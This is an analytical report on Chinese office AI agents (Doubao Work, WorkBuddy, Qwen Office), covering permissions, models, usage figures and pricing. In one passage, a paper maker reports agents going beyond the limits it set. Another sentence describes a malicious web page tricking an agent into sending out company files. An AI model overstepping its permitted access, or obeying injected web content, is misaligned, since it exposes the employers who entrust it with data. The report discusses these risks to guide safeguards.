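爱范儿's *入职要老板审批，上班是个「e 人」，豆包工作 AI 同事让我们离不开了* (2026) describes setting up an AI coworker in Doubao Work. The editors gave it a name, a picture, a department and a manager, and chose which colleagues could work with it. After an administrator approved it, the agent appeared in the company directory with its own identity and permissions, separate from any employee's account. Administrators decide who may create AI coworkers and can cap their monthly use.

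The editors made their agent a project coordinator and added it to the group chats of several teams. When an editor shared a news story, the agent could look for earlier discussions, enter the story in a shared table and ask the video team when they could film. It could also join a meeting if the owner had switched on AI summaries and allowed agents in. When someone asked which articles were late, the agent would check the table and the chats while the discussion continued. If something was missing, it could message the person who knew.

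An account manager could similarly ask for the client report in the team's chat, where the colleague could request changes without waiting for a forwarded file. What one editor taught the agent applied to everyone's later requests. This is convenient, but a wrong lesson also affects the whole team, which is presumably why 爱范儿 could inspect and edit the agent's memory in a management console.

AI coworkers can also work in a company's own systems, through connectors or by operating the screen. The company chooses whether the agent logs in with the permissions of the employee who made the request or with a shared service account. A shared account is simpler to set up, but if it has access to every client's orders, a junior employee might obtain them by asking the agent, unless the company restricts who can ask for what.

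The dairy company Adopt a Cow (认养一头牛) uses four AI coworkers in its supply chain, one each for milk shortages, production, shipping and orders. If a production line breaks down, an agent can detect this from a group chat, update the records, calculate which regions will run short and send a proposal to the person responsible. It calculates shortages using fixed rules, so staff can check why it predicts one.

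钛媒体's *豆包开始卖AI同事* (2026) adds two examples from engineering. At the carmaker IM Motors, the agent looks up earlier decisions during reviews with suppliers. The company says preparing the material for one topic takes five minutes instead of about half an hour. Bosch's developers use their agent to collect customers' fault reports from several chats and remind colleagues to deal with them.

The same article points out that permission to read a file shouldn't imply permission to change it, and that an agent able to draft a purchase order shouldn't necessarily be allowed to approve it. These limits matter more for AI coworkers than for personal agents, because ByteDance lets AI coworkers handle approvals and send company email. When a personal agent makes a mistake, the person who gave it the task is an obvious first person to hold responsible. An AI coworker formally reports to a manager, but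 ByteDance hasn't made clear whether that manager is responsible for a purchase the agent wrongly approved.

### A cautious customer

The tissue maker C&S Paper (Zhongshun Jierou) opened nearly 1,300 WorkBuddy accounts but kept the agent out of its core database. Its president, Gao Bo, began using WorkBuddy in June and was for a time the company's heaviest user. 郑's *WorkBuddy进入一家纸企，会发生什么* (2026) reports that the company has more than 5,000 people and that staff quickly took the first 500 accounts.

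The company uses the accounts to build tools as well as to write letters. With WorkBuddy, it built a budgeting tool that immediately recalculates the plan when Gao wants to put another 2 million yuan into a product category, a recalculation that took a week in Excel. A human resources manager built a staff appraisal system almost entirely by herself, and the IT department helped put it online. The chief digital officer, Yang Senlin, thinks such home-made tools may deserve 60 marks out of 100, and expects IT staff to improve or rebuild them.

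However, WorkBuddy can access only a separate copy of selected data. Employees can apply for wider permissions within that copy, but the company left out product recipes and other core secrets from the start.

Yang's reason was that, in its experiments with AI, the company had seen agents "climb over the wall", going beyond the limits it had set. If an agent ruins the separate database, the company can make another copy without touching the original. Doubao Work's Windows sandbox takes a similar approach on a single computer. But letting an agent inherit its user's permissions wouldn't be enough for C&S Paper, because the agent could still make a wrong change to a record that the user is allowed to change.

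Because WorkBuddy uses a copy of selected data kept separate from the core database, somebody has to choose the data and keep the copy up to date, and WorkBuddy can't complete work that requires a change in the database itself. An account manager could have it analyse a client's sales for the report if the selected data included those figures, but a person or another program would have to correct the original record.

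It also doesn't make the analysis right. In his requests, Gao tells WorkBuddy to check its figures and conclusions. Yang sometimes runs two separate tasks, one to do the analysis and one to look for errors in it. That should catch some mistakes, but both tasks could misread the same column in the same way. Yang says managers remain responsible, since the AI won't bear the consequences of a bad decision.

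### Official warnings and Doubao Work's certificates

C&S Paper's caution resembles the spring's official warnings about OpenClaw, an open-source program. Those warnings were not about Doubao Work, WorkBuddy or Qwen Office, which have controls that OpenClaw's early users mostly had to arrange themselves, such as central permissions and usage limits. WorkBuddy's access to WeCom also ends automatically when an employee leaves, according to 钛媒体's *企业微信与WorkBuddy联合发布新版本* (2026).

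A malicious web page could still trick the account manager's agent into sending out company files. Inherited permissions wouldn't prevent this, because the manager is allowed to read those files. A confirmation prompt before sending would help, as long as the manager reads it.

At the launch, ByteDance described Doubao Work as among the first office agents in China to pass two certifications, one for "office agent capability" and one for "cloud benchmark testing". DoNews and Wallstreetcn's *字节加入企业办公Agent大战* (2026) both repeat this in their passages on security, but neither names the body that awarded the certificates or describes the tests.

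Judging by their names, the first certificate covers what the agent can do, and the second covers some measure of how it performs in the cloud. Neither name refers to security. The tests may have included attacks by malicious web pages or attempts to reach another employee's files, but the names don't establish this, so a company would need to see the test criteria and results before connecting its client records.

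## Whose models do the work, and how good is it?

Tencent trains the Hunyuan models (Hy for short), Alibaba trains Qwen and ByteDance trains Doubao. By mid-November their office agents also offered models from smaller Chinese companies, mainly Zhipu's GLM, Moonshot AI's Kimi and DeepSeek. An account manager can now give the same client report to Kimi K3.1 Pro in either Doubao Work or Qwen Office, and any consistent difference in the results will come from the harness and the work context.

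### The models on offer in December

| | Doubao Work | WorkBuddy | Qwen Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own models | Doubao 2.1 Pro and Lite | Hy4 and Hy3 | Qwen4-Max and Qwen3.8-Flash |
| Outside models | Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GLM, Kimi, DeepSeek and MiniMax models | Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3 and its Flash version, DeepSeek V4 Pro and V4.1 Flash, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, Step 5 Preview |
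| Latest change | 12 November | 4 November | 16 November |

WorkBuddy had outside models before Qwen Office did, and Tencent has kept releasing new models of its own. It released Hy3 on 6 July, a preview of Hy4 on 28 August and the finished Hy4 on 4 November. Hy4 follows instructions more closely and handles long documents better than the preview did, according to 凤凰网科技's *用户一天就把额度“用爆了”，混元Hy4紧急扩容十倍* (2026). It can also interpret images, so it can check a screenshot of a slide it has just made and correct the layout.

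ByteDance opened Doubao Work to outside models on 29 October for companies on team and enterprise plans. Other users got them two weeks later (凤凰网科技, *豆包工作接入Kimi、GLM和DeepSeek模型，不同模型按倍率消耗额度*, 2026). ByteDance turned the outside models on by default for companies, but administrators can restrict them to certain people or devices (李, *豆包工作开放企业第三方模型调用能力*, 2026). An employer that has checked only how ByteDance's own models handle its files may want to turn the outside models off until it knows where they run.

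Alibaba changed the models in Qwen Office more than once. The product opened with Qwen3.8-Max, and *"千问办公"首发上线GLM-5.3、DeepSeek V4 Pro两款模型* (每日经济新闻, 2026) reports that its official account announced the addition of GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 14 August. But at the end of October, 郑 found mainly Alibaba's own options in the menu and described Qwen Office as the exception among its competitors. *千问办公上线Qwen4、MiniMax等10款模型* (杨, 2026) also lists only three earlier choices: standard, advanced and Qwen3.8-Max. Alibaba had probably withdrawn the two outside models or made them harder to find. The November update offered ten models to individuals and to companies on the standard plan.

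### Selling a competitor's model

Jiang Qingyun, an agent developer whom the outlet 定焦One interviewed in July, didn't consider Tencent's own models a strength. But he thought Tencent had made a business out of this weakness, because WorkBuddy users buy their credits from Tencent whichever model they use. Tencent can pay the model's maker for each request or, if the maker has published the model, run it on its own servers. Either way, the customer's files and saved skills stay in WorkBuddy. When another company releases a better model, Tencent can add it without waiting for its own researchers to catch up.

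Tencent gives up part of the income if it has to pay a supplier. It also loses a way to stand out, since Alibaba and ByteDance can sell the same model. A supplier can also become a competitor. DeepSeek, whose models all three products offer, now has its own agent, DeepSeek Harness.

Alibaba also benefits from using its own model, according to 郑, because every improvement to Qwen directly improves Qwen Office, and its researchers can see what to fix from the tasks people give Qwen Office. When a user picks GLM-5.3 instead, Alibaba learns less about Qwen. It can still learn which models succeed at which tasks, how long they take and how many tokens they use, which would help it choose a model for later tasks.

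Each additional model also makes the harness harder to maintain. Models differ in how much text they can take in, how they call tools and how they format their answers, so a skill that works well with one may fail with another.

Few office workers know whether GLM-5.3 or DeepSeek V4 Pro is better at checking a plan. Qwen Office recommends Qwen4-Max for complicated reasoning and cheaper Flash models for writing copy or extracting information, according to 智东西's *终于！千问办公敞开大门，Kimi、GLM、DeepSeek都来了* (2026). Ideally the agent would choose the model itself, which engineers call routing. Alibaba's Qoder already has an automatic setting, but 郑 reported in August, in *千问办公引入智谱、DeepSeek，打响模型聚合大战*, that the industry hadn't agreed on whether to choose a model for each request or for a whole task. Switching models partway through a task could save money on the easy steps, but the new model would have to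 process everything the agent had done so far.

### Why so many people chose Hy3

Analysys found that over 60% of WorkBuddy users who chose a model themselves chose Tencent's Hy3. Hy3 was free at the time, while other models used up credits, so the figure doesn't necessarily contradict Jiang's view that Tencent's models were mediocre. Tencent repeatedly extended the free offer, first to 5 August (东方财富网, *腾讯WorkBuddy 6月单月访问量超2000万*, 2026) and eventually to 15 November.

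Analysys published the figure on 20 July in a report on the second quarter, but Hy3 arrived in WorkBuddy only on 6 July. The figure must therefore describe either two weeks of use at most or an earlier test version. It also leaves out everyone who never opened the list of models. This makes it poor evidence that Hy3 was better than DeepSeek or Kimi, but it does suggest that many people found Hy3 good enough for their work and saw no need to spend credits on another model.

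Hy4 was popular too, and Tencent struggled to meet demand. The August preview caused queues on its first day, as 凤凰网科技's *腾讯混元Hy4 preview调用激增，WorkBuddy已紧急扩容* (2026) reports. When the finished version came out in November, many people used up their trial allowance within a day. Tencent expanded Hy4's capacity tenfold but warned that limits could return at busy times, and advised people to switch to Hy3 or leave less urgent tasks until the evening. Waiting until evening is awkward for office users, who mostly work during the day, but they can at least switch to another model.

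### ByteDance's June results

ByteDance's research team, Seed, released Seed 2.1, which users know as Doubao 2.1, on 23 June. Seed's *Seed2.1 Officially Released* (2026) reports that the Pro version scored highest among the models compared on GDPval. GDPval tests models on tasks from real jobs and measures the quality and economic value of the finished work, which is close to what people want from an office agent.

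On Agents' Last Exam, a set of harder and more specialised professional tasks, ByteDance Seed places Seed 2.1 Pro in the top tier but doesn't claim first place. The team points out that the test was so new that developers had had little time to optimise their models for it, which makes it a better measure of how a model handles unfamiliar work. By that reasoning, the top-tier result is stronger evidence of the model's ability than its first place on GDPval.

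Some of the other tests in the announcement are ByteDance's own, including CreativeWork, in which an agent must use the document program Notion and the design programs Canva and Figma. ByteDance acknowledged that the model could still improve on the hardest open-ended tasks.

Price was a large part of Doubao 2.1 Pro's appeal. 智东西's *字节掀桌！豆包2.1成本暴砍80%，编程追平Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) reports that it cost nearly 80% less to use than Anthropic's Claude Opus models of the time. For a weekly sales summary, a slightly worse model at about a fifth of the price is probably the better choice.

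### Newer models, except at ByteDance

Those comparisons were out of date by the autumn. In November, 爱范儿's *实测腾讯Hy4* (2026) named Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 as foreign models to compare with Hy4. Tencent's own results put Hy4 ahead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on several tests. ByteDance chose the same three outside models for Doubao Work. If Hy4's lead extends to office tasks, Tencent no longer needs to make up for a weak model, and Jiang's description of its strategy is out of date.

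Alibaba's main improvement was in cost. In an evaluation called Work360, the average cost of a task fell 58%, from 26.58 yuan with Qwen3.8-Max to 11.16 yuan with Qwen4-Max. Both models have 2.4 trillion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training, but Qwen4-Max uses 71 billion of them for each token instead of 95 billion, so it needs less computing per token. That reduction could lower the cost by only about a quarter, so the new model presumably also uses fewer tokens or costs less for other reasons. Even 11 yuan is over 20 times the half-yuan that one Chinese founder estimated for an OpenClaw task in the spring, which suggests that Work360's tasks are much longer.

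ByteDance had no comparable release. It had planned to release Doubao 2.2 in August but postponed it to improve coding, tool use and agent abilities, according to IT之家's *消息称字节跳动豆包大模型2.2将推迟发布，原计划8月推出* (2026). 钛媒体's *豆包死磕“10万亿”* reports that ByteDance upgraded 2.1 Pro in September but still hadn't released 2.2 by 7 December. Doubao Work therefore depends on a model generation two months older than the product.

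The delay is partly due to a decision about how to train models. Training a model on the answers of a stronger one, known as distillation, can improve it quickly, but ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the Seed team in July that he opposed this. *字节讨论训超5万亿参数模型，张一鸣：不蒸馏、别被Coding这种短期热点影响* (陈 and 高, 2026) reports his argument that distillation copies what Claude can already do, so a company that relies on it can get closer to Claude but is unlikely to overtake it. He was willing to let ByteDance's models lag behind the industry for a while.

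On 3 December, Zhu Wenjia, one of Seed's managers, gave a more practical reason not to add a large amount of distilled data late in training. The model improves, but the team can no longer tell whether its own earlier work was any good. *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线* (邓 and 张, 2026) also reports his plan to make the next model considerably larger. In August, ByteDance was discussing a model with over 5 trillion parameters, about twice as many as Qwen3.8-Max.

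Outside models are important to ByteDance because they give Seed more time to develop its next model. Doubao Work customers who are dissatisfied with Doubao 2.1 can use Kimi K3.1 Pro in the meantime and remain ByteDance customers, although there is a risk that they may get used to Kimi.

### What reviewers found

爱范儿 tested Qwen Office with Qwen3.8-Max on the day it opened to the public. The reviewer asked what was filling up a nearly full Mac, and the agent produced a report that sorted files into those the reviewer could safely delete, those that needed checking and those that were personal. It also turned Apple's quarterly results into a page of charts, with the original figures at the bottom for readers to check. For a presentation on an invented desk lamp, it proposed an outline, let the reviewer pick a visual style and made 11 slides that didn't all look alike.

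Qwen Office's weakest point was its warning before shutting down a running program. The warning included only a process number and a note that unsaved work might be lost. Without the program's name or the reason for closing it, the reviewer couldn't make an informed choice about whether to approve. The warning before deleting a file was clearer, with details of which file it was and what the command would do.

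The same publication tried Hy4 in WorkBuddy before the model's release, with access from Tencent. From a one-sentence request, WorkBuddy made an interactive 3D animation of a pelican riding a bicycle, which the reviewer thought looked as good as the versions by Opus 5.5 and GPT-6. The task tests coding and visual judgement, but has little to do with office work such as expense reports.

鸿辰's column for DoNews describes a similar test of Doubao Work, an animation of a rocket launching and returning to be caught by its tower. The agent took about 50 minutes and got details right, such as the fins that unfold as the rocket comes down. The column is full of praise for ByteDance, but the agent was running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so any credit for the result should be split between ByteDance for the harness and DeepSeek for the model.

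These reviews give no scores, and each used a different task and model, so they can't establish which product is best. The 虎嗅网 comparison of desktop agents mentioned earlier found no decisive gap, and these reviews agree with it that all three products can finish a fairly complicated job from a short request.

In a June test of Doubao's paid edition, 林 (2026), in *豆包专业版来了，Seed2.1 如何落到真实流程里？*, gave Seed 2.1 Pro a more suitable assignment, which was to write a management briefing from an online shop's transaction records. The agent had to check for missing values, returned orders and impossible prices, support every conclusion with data, avoid presenting correlations as causes, and say when the data couldn't answer a question. Giving this job to all three office agents with the same Kimi model would compare their harnesses. Repeating it with each company's own model would show how much that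 model improves or worsens the results.

### Wukong's trouble with documents

The most serious complaints about any of these companies' agents concern Wukong, Alibaba's earlier agent. The complaints came from inside Alibaba. The business outlet 字母榜 first reported them, and 窦 repeats them. When Wukong edited a DingTalk document, it sometimes failed to distinguish between adding text at the end and replacing existing text. In some documents it deleted pictures or replaced content with the word "loading".

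A better model might have understood the instruction to add rather than replace. But the word "loading" suggests that Wukong may have read the document before all of it had appeared on the screen and then saved the incomplete version, in which case even an excellent model would have ruined the file. Although the complaints don't establish the cause, they are a reason to judge office agents both on whether they preserve the original document and on how good the new text is.

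These faults also reflect badly on DingTalk's engineers, who had rebuilt its functions for agents. Qwen Office most likely uses QoderWork's core, so it may not have inherited them.

### Are Chinese agents good enough?

Jiang told 定焦One that most everyday office tasks are fiddly but need little complicated reasoning, and that the Chinese products are more than capable of them. People choose a product by how easy it is to open and set up, and by whether it needs special network settings, as foreign services often do in China. But professional developers with difficult problems rarely use WorkBuddy and similar agents to write code. They prefer to pay for Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, and some have several accounts.

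ByteDance has reason to dispute the second half of Jiang's view, but in December Zhu acknowledged that the company remained clearly behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Jiang spoke before Hy4 and Qwen4-Max came out, so the gap in coding may have narrowed, but OpenAI and Anthropic have also released new models since July.

Routine work may be easy to reason about and still be easy to get wrong. Qwen Office, for example, drew a pie chart for a reviewer who had asked for a bar chart, a request that doesn't take a more intelligent model to understand. Office workers need an agent that makes such mistakes rarely enough that checking its work takes less time than doing the work themselves, and a model's score on a difficult exam is weak evidence of that.

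Jiang's distinction also applies better to tasks than to people. An accountant may need an agent to write routine summaries all month and then, at year's end, a script that reconciles millions of payments. WorkBuddy users at Shanghai Jahwa did something similar with delivery bills, so a Chinese agent can handle at least some of this harder work when the user knows how to test the result.

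## What do the usage figures show?

WorkBuddy came first in every ranking of office agents up to September. Qwen Office overtook it in October, but the October count included people who used Qwen Office inside DingTalk, and the September count seems to have left them out. Qwen Office's lead may therefore be due more to the change in counting than to a change in usage. Doubao Work came third in October after a steep rise, which is hard to interpret for a similar reason.

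### The June visits

On 20 July Analysys published its second-quarter report on office agents, covering 17 Chinese desktop products. WorkBuddy had the most visits in June, with 20.97 million, followed by the Chinese edition of ByteDance's coding program, TRAE IDE, with 12.79 million and QoderWork with 7.88 million, according to 鞭牛士's *腾讯WorkBuddy单月访问量破2000万，领先中国PC端AI原生办公智能体* (2026). 定焦One adds up each company's products and puts the total at 60.62 million.

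| | Products counted | Visits in June | Share | Share without TRAE IDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | WorkBuddy, CodeBuddy, QClaw, Marvis | 32.62 million | 53.8% | 68.2% |
| ByteDance | TRAE IDE, Coze | 14.41 million | 23.8% | 3.4% |
| Alibaba | QoderWork, Wukong | 9.19 million | 15.2% | 19.2% |
| Others | nine products | 4.40 million | 7.3% | 9.2% |

WorkBuddy had about 9 million visits in March, according to 杨 in *中信建投：从Chat走向Work，AI Coding后的下一潜力市场*. Monthly visits more than doubled in three months, but WorkBuddy was open to the public for only 23 days of March, so the daily average rose by a little less than double, from about 390,000 to 700,000.

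It isn't clear what Analysys counts as a visit. 定焦One describes the figures as visits to web pages on a PC, while *China's desktop AI* (Zhu, 2026) describes them as visits through PC programs. The difference matters because someone can use WorkBuddy's desktop program without opening its website. Both articles warn that visits are not the same as users or paying customers.

定焦One still considers PC visits a better sign of real work than phone use, because people who open an office agent on a computer usually have a document to write or a table to fill in. That is reasonable, though many visitors in June were presumably just trying out a new product.

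### Coding tools among the office agents

TRAE IDE, a coding program, received nearly nine-tenths of ByteDance's 14.41 million visits in June. Coze received the other 1.62 million. Jiang Qingyun told 定焦One that TRAE's second place was "a bit awkward", because it competes with coding programs such as Cursor rather than with WorkBuddy.

For a fair comparison, Tencent's CodeBuddy should be excluded too. 定焦One doesn't give CodeBuddy's visits separately, but CodeBuddy, QClaw and Marvis had 11.65 million visits between them. Without the two coding tools, Tencent's share would be between 58% and 68%, depending on how many of those visits were CodeBuddy's. Counting coding tools therefore made Tencent's lead in office agents look smaller than it was.

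The report also left out Doubao's office mode, which was the ByteDance product that most resembled an office agent at the time. It didn't count TRAE Work either, since the only ByteDance products on the list were TRAE IDE and Coze. The office mode had been on sale for only a week by the end of June, so counting it would have added little. But Jiang said in July that Doubao's office functions were quite good and that plenty of people used them, whereas TRAE Work was only so-so. As a measure of office work, Analysys's figure for ByteDance was too high because it included TRAE IDE and too low because it left out Doubao, and nobody has published the number needed to correct it.

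Analysys's September count shows a much bigger market, with over 300 million visits to 20 products. 陈 (2026), in *3个月访问量增长近5倍！AI办公赛道升温，腾讯、阿里、字节加速布局*, reports 117.32 million visits for three Tencent products, 60.25 million for Qwen Office and 57.51 million for ByteDance. Tencent's visits more than tripled, but its share fell from 54% to at most 39%.

ByteDance's September total still includes its coding program, TRAE. 钛媒体's *800万对1000万，腾讯字节又在AI办公杠上了* gives 30.39 million visits for Doubao Work, which leaves about 27 million for TRAE, more than twice its June figure. So Doubao Work had roughly half as many visits as Qwen Office in its first full month, although ByteDance's and Alibaba's totals are almost level.

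### From visits to people

One person can make many visits, so WorkBuddy's 20.97 million visits in June came from far fewer people. AI Product Rankings counted 11.15 million monthly desktop users for WorkBuddy in July, and 齐鲁晚报's *AI办公桌面端月活超3000万，WorkBuddy与百度搭子包揽总榜前二* (2026) reports that this was 304% more than the month before. That implies about 2.8 million users in June, who made between seven and eight visits each on average. Different firms counted the visits and the users, so this is only a rough estimate, but it suggests that the average user opened WorkBuddy about twice a week.

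Commentators sometimes confuse visits with users. 虎嗅网's *豆包工作，比你想象的更能打* (2026) argues that ByteDance could easily steer Doubao's users to Doubao Work, and says WorkBuddy has nearly a twentieth as many monthly users as Doubao's 382 million. That ratio is about right for WorkBuddy's 20.97 million visits, but its 2.8 million desktop users were less than a hundredth of Doubao's total.

The main counts since then are these:

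| Month | What it measures | WorkBuddy | Qwen Office | Doubao Work | Baidu's agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | monthly desktop users (AI Product Rankings) | 11.15 million | not yet public | not yet public | 6.74 million |
| September | desktop visits (Analysys) | 85.34 million | 60.25 million | 30.39 million | no figure |
| September | monthly users (QuestMobile) | 32.35 million | 7.9 million | 2.05 million, PC only | 9.77 million |
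| October | monthly users on all devices (QuestMobile) | 36.67 million | 46.71 million | 19.26 million | no figure |
| November | daily users (the companies) | over 10 million | no figure | over 8 million | no figure |

### Baidu in second place

Baidu's agent, Baidu Dazi (百度搭子, roughly "Baidu companion"), had the second most users in both July and September. It and WorkBuddy together had about 60% of the 30 million monthly desktop users in July, according to 东方财富网's *AI办公桌面端月活超3000万 WorkBuddy与百度搭子名列前二* (2026).

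Dazi grew faster than WorkBuddy, but from a very small base. Growth rates from AI Product Rankings and QuestMobile both imply that it had just under 600,000 users in June. 李 (2026), in *3大巨头、19款应用，争抢AI时代的第一张船票*, points out that Dazi's phone app came out only in August, so a large part of its third-quarter growth came from a version that didn't exist in June.

Ding Boran, an investor, told 李 that Baidu may struggle to turn these users into business customers, since it has no workplace platform as large as WeCom, DingTalk or Feishu. Baidu can connect Dazi to other companies' software, but its rivals' agents are already in the apps where people chat and keep their documents.

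In October Baidu was no longer in QuestMobile's top three. This doesn't necessarily mean Dazi lost users, because Qwen Office and Doubao Work both gained many once the count included people who used them inside workplace platforms.

### Thirteen million users a day?

On 21 July 吴 reported that WorkBuddy had passed 13 million daily users that month, but AI Product Rankings counted only 11.15 million monthly users in July. A product can't have more daily users than monthly users if both are counted the same way. However, the AI Product Rankings count leaves out phones, so both figures could be right if enough people used WorkBuddy only on a phone.

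Later figures make this unlikely. According to 李, QuestMobile's September count for WorkBuddy, which does include phones, was 647% higher than three months before, so WorkBuddy had about 4.3 million monthly users in June. It would have had to gain at least 9 million users within three weeks and have nearly all of them return every day. In early November, after four months of growth, Tencent claimed only "more than 10 million" daily users. If WorkBuddy had already had 13 million in July, Tencent would have had good reason to say so.

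The 13 million may be a monthly figure mistaken for a daily one, since it falls between the monthly totals of 4.3 million for June and 32.4 million for September. This is a guess, and 吴 gives neither a source nor a definition for the figure. Either way, it is poor evidence that WorkBuddy lost daily users between July and November.

Tencent's November figure of 10 million daily users is also hard to reconcile with the visits. That many users would make at least 10 million visits a day, but WorkBuddy's 85.34 million desktop visits in September average 2.8 million a day. WorkBuddy didn't grow nearly enough in between to explain the gap, since QuestMobile's monthly count rose by only 13% from September to October. Most of the use behind Tencent's figure must therefore be of a kind that Analysys doesn't count, such as tasks sent from a phone and perhaps work in the desktop program itself.

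### How Qwen Office came first in October

In QuestMobile's September ranking, WorkBuddy had four times as many monthly users as Qwen Office. A month later, Qwen Office led with 46.71 million users to WorkBuddy's 36.67 million, according to 界面's *QuestMobile：AI办公月活规模近2亿，千问办公多端月活第一* (2026). This would mean that Qwen Office's user count grew almost sixfold in a month. There was no obvious cause for such a jump in October, since Qwen Office 2.0 came out only on 9 November.

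The September and October counts probably cover different things. 徐 and 周 say that the October figure includes people who used Qwen Office through DingTalk. According to 钛媒体, the September figure for WorkBuddy already combined three platforms, while the one for Doubao Work covered only PCs. If QuestMobile also left DingTalk out of Qwen Office's September figure, that would explain the jump. The increases fit this explanation, with Qwen Office gaining 39 million users, Doubao Work 17 million and WorkBuddy only 4 million.

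There is a good case for counting use inside DingTalk. 徐 and 周 describe how the department store chain Intime (银泰百货) sells vouchers during live broadcasts. Before a voucher goes on sale, five employees check about 50 pieces of information across more than 60 DingTalk groups. Shop assistants send in the details from their phones and the five employees compare them on computers, so a count of desktop programs would miss most of the people involved.

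徐 and 周 also say that QuestMobile counted only people who interacted with Qwen Office during the month, not everyone whose employer had switched it on. This makes the 46.71 million a far better measure of use than Alibaba's own totals, such as the 30 million registrations in the first month. By December Alibaba claimed over 55 million business users alone, more than the total number of people who used the product in October, so its figure almost certainly includes many people who have access but seldom or never use it.

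However, a single question in a DingTalk group would probably count as an interaction. Across all the AI office products that QuestMobile tracks, people used the PC versions about 1.76 billion times in October, or roughly 21 times per user, and the phone versions about 1.08 billion times, or roughly 10 times per user. If many of Qwen Office's users are on phones, people may not be doing the most work with it, even though it has the most users.

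QuestMobile also seems to count some people twice. Its October total of 193 million users is the sum of 82.3 million PC users and just over 110 million phone users, so someone who starts a report on a laptop and checks it on a phone would count as two users. If the product totals work the same way, they are too high for agents that people use on both devices, and it isn't clear which of the three has the most inflated total.

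The 193 million figure doesn't measure the size of the office agent market either. QuestMobile already counted more than 100 million users in the category in January, before WorkBuddy was public, so the category must include a lot of other software. Qwen Office's users are about 24% of the total, but its share of office agent users must be considerably higher.

A survey avoids some of these problems by asking people directly. Analysys asked 1,200 users of office agents what they had used in the past three months, and 55% named WorkBuddy. 第一财经's *字节、腾讯同时披露核心数据，AI办公进入实战期* (2026) reports that Qwen Office and Doubao Work came next, without giving their percentages. Among people who used WorkBuddy as their main agent, 92% used it frequently, compared with 88% for Qwen Office. This four-point gap could easily be chance, because the 1,200 people were divided among several products. The 55% is stronger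 evidence that WorkBuddy had reached the most people, although a three-month window favours the product that has been available longest.

### How much of Doubao Work's growth is new?

On 18 November, the same day as Tencent's results, ByteDance announced that Doubao Work had passed 8 million daily users. 财新网's *腾讯WorkBuddy和豆包办公日活破千万和800万 办公智能体竞争加剧* (2026) concludes that Tencent was ahead on users. It probably was, but each company chose its own definition of a daily user, and Tencent's figure dates from early November, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent, ByteDance Tout AI Office App Gains as User Numbers Surge*. Alibaba doesn't appear to have published a daily user figure for Qwen Office.

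Some of Doubao Work's users were already using ByteDance's office AI under another name. 钛媒体 found in Feishu's billing documents that Feishu aily became Doubao Work Partner on 14 August, 11 days before the launch. Feishu's entry point for Doubao's enterprise edition then became the entry point for Doubao Work. People who kept using aily or the enterprise edition as before could therefore appear in Doubao Work's figures.

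ByteDance hasn't said how many people this affected. It is unlikely to be most of the 8 million, since Doubao's enterprise and paid editions were new at the launch. Aily was older, but it was a tool for companies on the smallest of the three workplace platforms.

A larger share of the growth probably came from people who already had Doubao or Feishu open and tried the new button. QuestMobile found only 2.05 million monthly users for Doubao Work on PCs in September. To reach 8 million daily users in November through the PC program alone, ByteDance would have needed about four times as many people, all using it every day. People who opened Doubao Work in Feishu's phone app could make up much of the difference. They were using an agent in a new way, but many were already ByteDance's users, whereas someone who installs WorkBuddy has at least decided to get an office agent.

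钛媒体 cautions that September isn't a good basis for comparison because it fell in the middle of Doubao Work's first big push for users. The free month that ByteDance offered at launch also ran through most of September. By November, the first people to take up the offer had already had to decide whether to pay for the subscription, which makes the 8 million somewhat more impressive.

The October and November figures together suggest unusually regular use of Doubao Work. Eight million daily users would be about 42% of Doubao Work's 19.26 million monthly users, while WorkBuddy's 10 million would be about 27% of its monthly users. Employees who see the agent in Feishu every morning may well use it more often. But ByteDance hasn't said whether daily users include people who open Doubao Work without giving it a task. If they do, the count will include many people who tapped its tab at the bottom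 of Feishu by accident.

### Li Yingtao's forecast

In July, Li Yingtao, a partner at the consulting firm 嘉世咨询, told 定焦One that Tencent's strategy was "traffic entry", because WeChat and WeCom bring it users cheaply, but that it understood companies' complicated processes less well than Alibaba did. He called Alibaba's strategy "enterprise infrastructure". In his view, Alibaba knew how companies buy software and meet regulations, but it had less consumer traffic and was dividing its resources among three agents.

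Li called ByteDance's approach "technology product". ByteDance improved its models quickly and was strong in coding, but he doubted that its reputation among programmers would carry over to office workers, and Feishu was smaller than the other two platforms. This part of his description went out of date within weeks, when ByteDance reorganised around Doubao. An unnamed industry source told 第一财经 in November that WorkBuddy first wins individual users, who then get their employers' attention, while Doubao Work and Qwen Office enter companies through products those companies already use.

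Li expected Tencent to stay first in the short term, but thought Alibaba had a chance of taking first place in the second half of the year, once it had connected Qwen Office with its other products. He added that ByteDance's user numbers could rise sharply if it closely integrated Doubao with Feishu.

He was commenting on Analysys's ranking, so the fairest test is the same firm's visit counts. In June WorkBuddy had 2.3 times as many visits as QoderWork and Wukong combined. By September it had only 1.4 times as many as Qwen Office, because Alibaba's visits had grown more than sixfold and WorkBuddy's about fourfold. Alibaba was still second, and Analysys has not yet published fourth-quarter figures.

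Alibaba took first place in QuestMobile's October count through the connection with DingTalk, which Li had made a condition of his forecast. He had said only that Alibaba had a chance, so almost any result would have fit his forecast. But he made the forecast when Alibaba's agents had the fewest visits of the three companies and Qwen Office wasn't yet open to the public, and he was right about the direction for both Alibaba and ByteDance.

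## What do the products charge, and do they pay?

On 18 November Tencent and ByteDance gave revenue figures for their office agents for the first time. WorkBuddy's sales were running at over 500 million dollars a year, and Doubao Work had over 2 billion yuan (about 300 million dollars) of annual recurring revenue from businesses. These are large sums for products that had been on sale for less than nine months, but they are small compared with what Tencent is spending on AI. Neither company has shown that its agent covers its costs.

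### What an individual pays

All three companies let people use their agents free up to a limit and charge those who want more.

| | Individuals, yuan a month | Companies, yuan per person a month |
|---|---|---|
| WorkBuddy | free; credits as needed; top plan 700, with 50,000 credits | 198, with 2,000 credits each; 316 for a higher edition |
| Qwen Office | free; 78; 158 | 198 at launch; also part of DingTalk's paid versions since October |
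| Doubao Work | free; 68, 200 or 500 for Doubao's paid edition | 198 for a team plan |

WorkBuddy's top personal plan cost 700 yuan before Tencent turned it into a Buddy One membership in October. 郑 reports that, at the same price, subscribers now also get paid versions of Tencent Meeting and Tencent Docs, plus a terabyte of shared storage. The plan is for people who use the agent for much of the working day.

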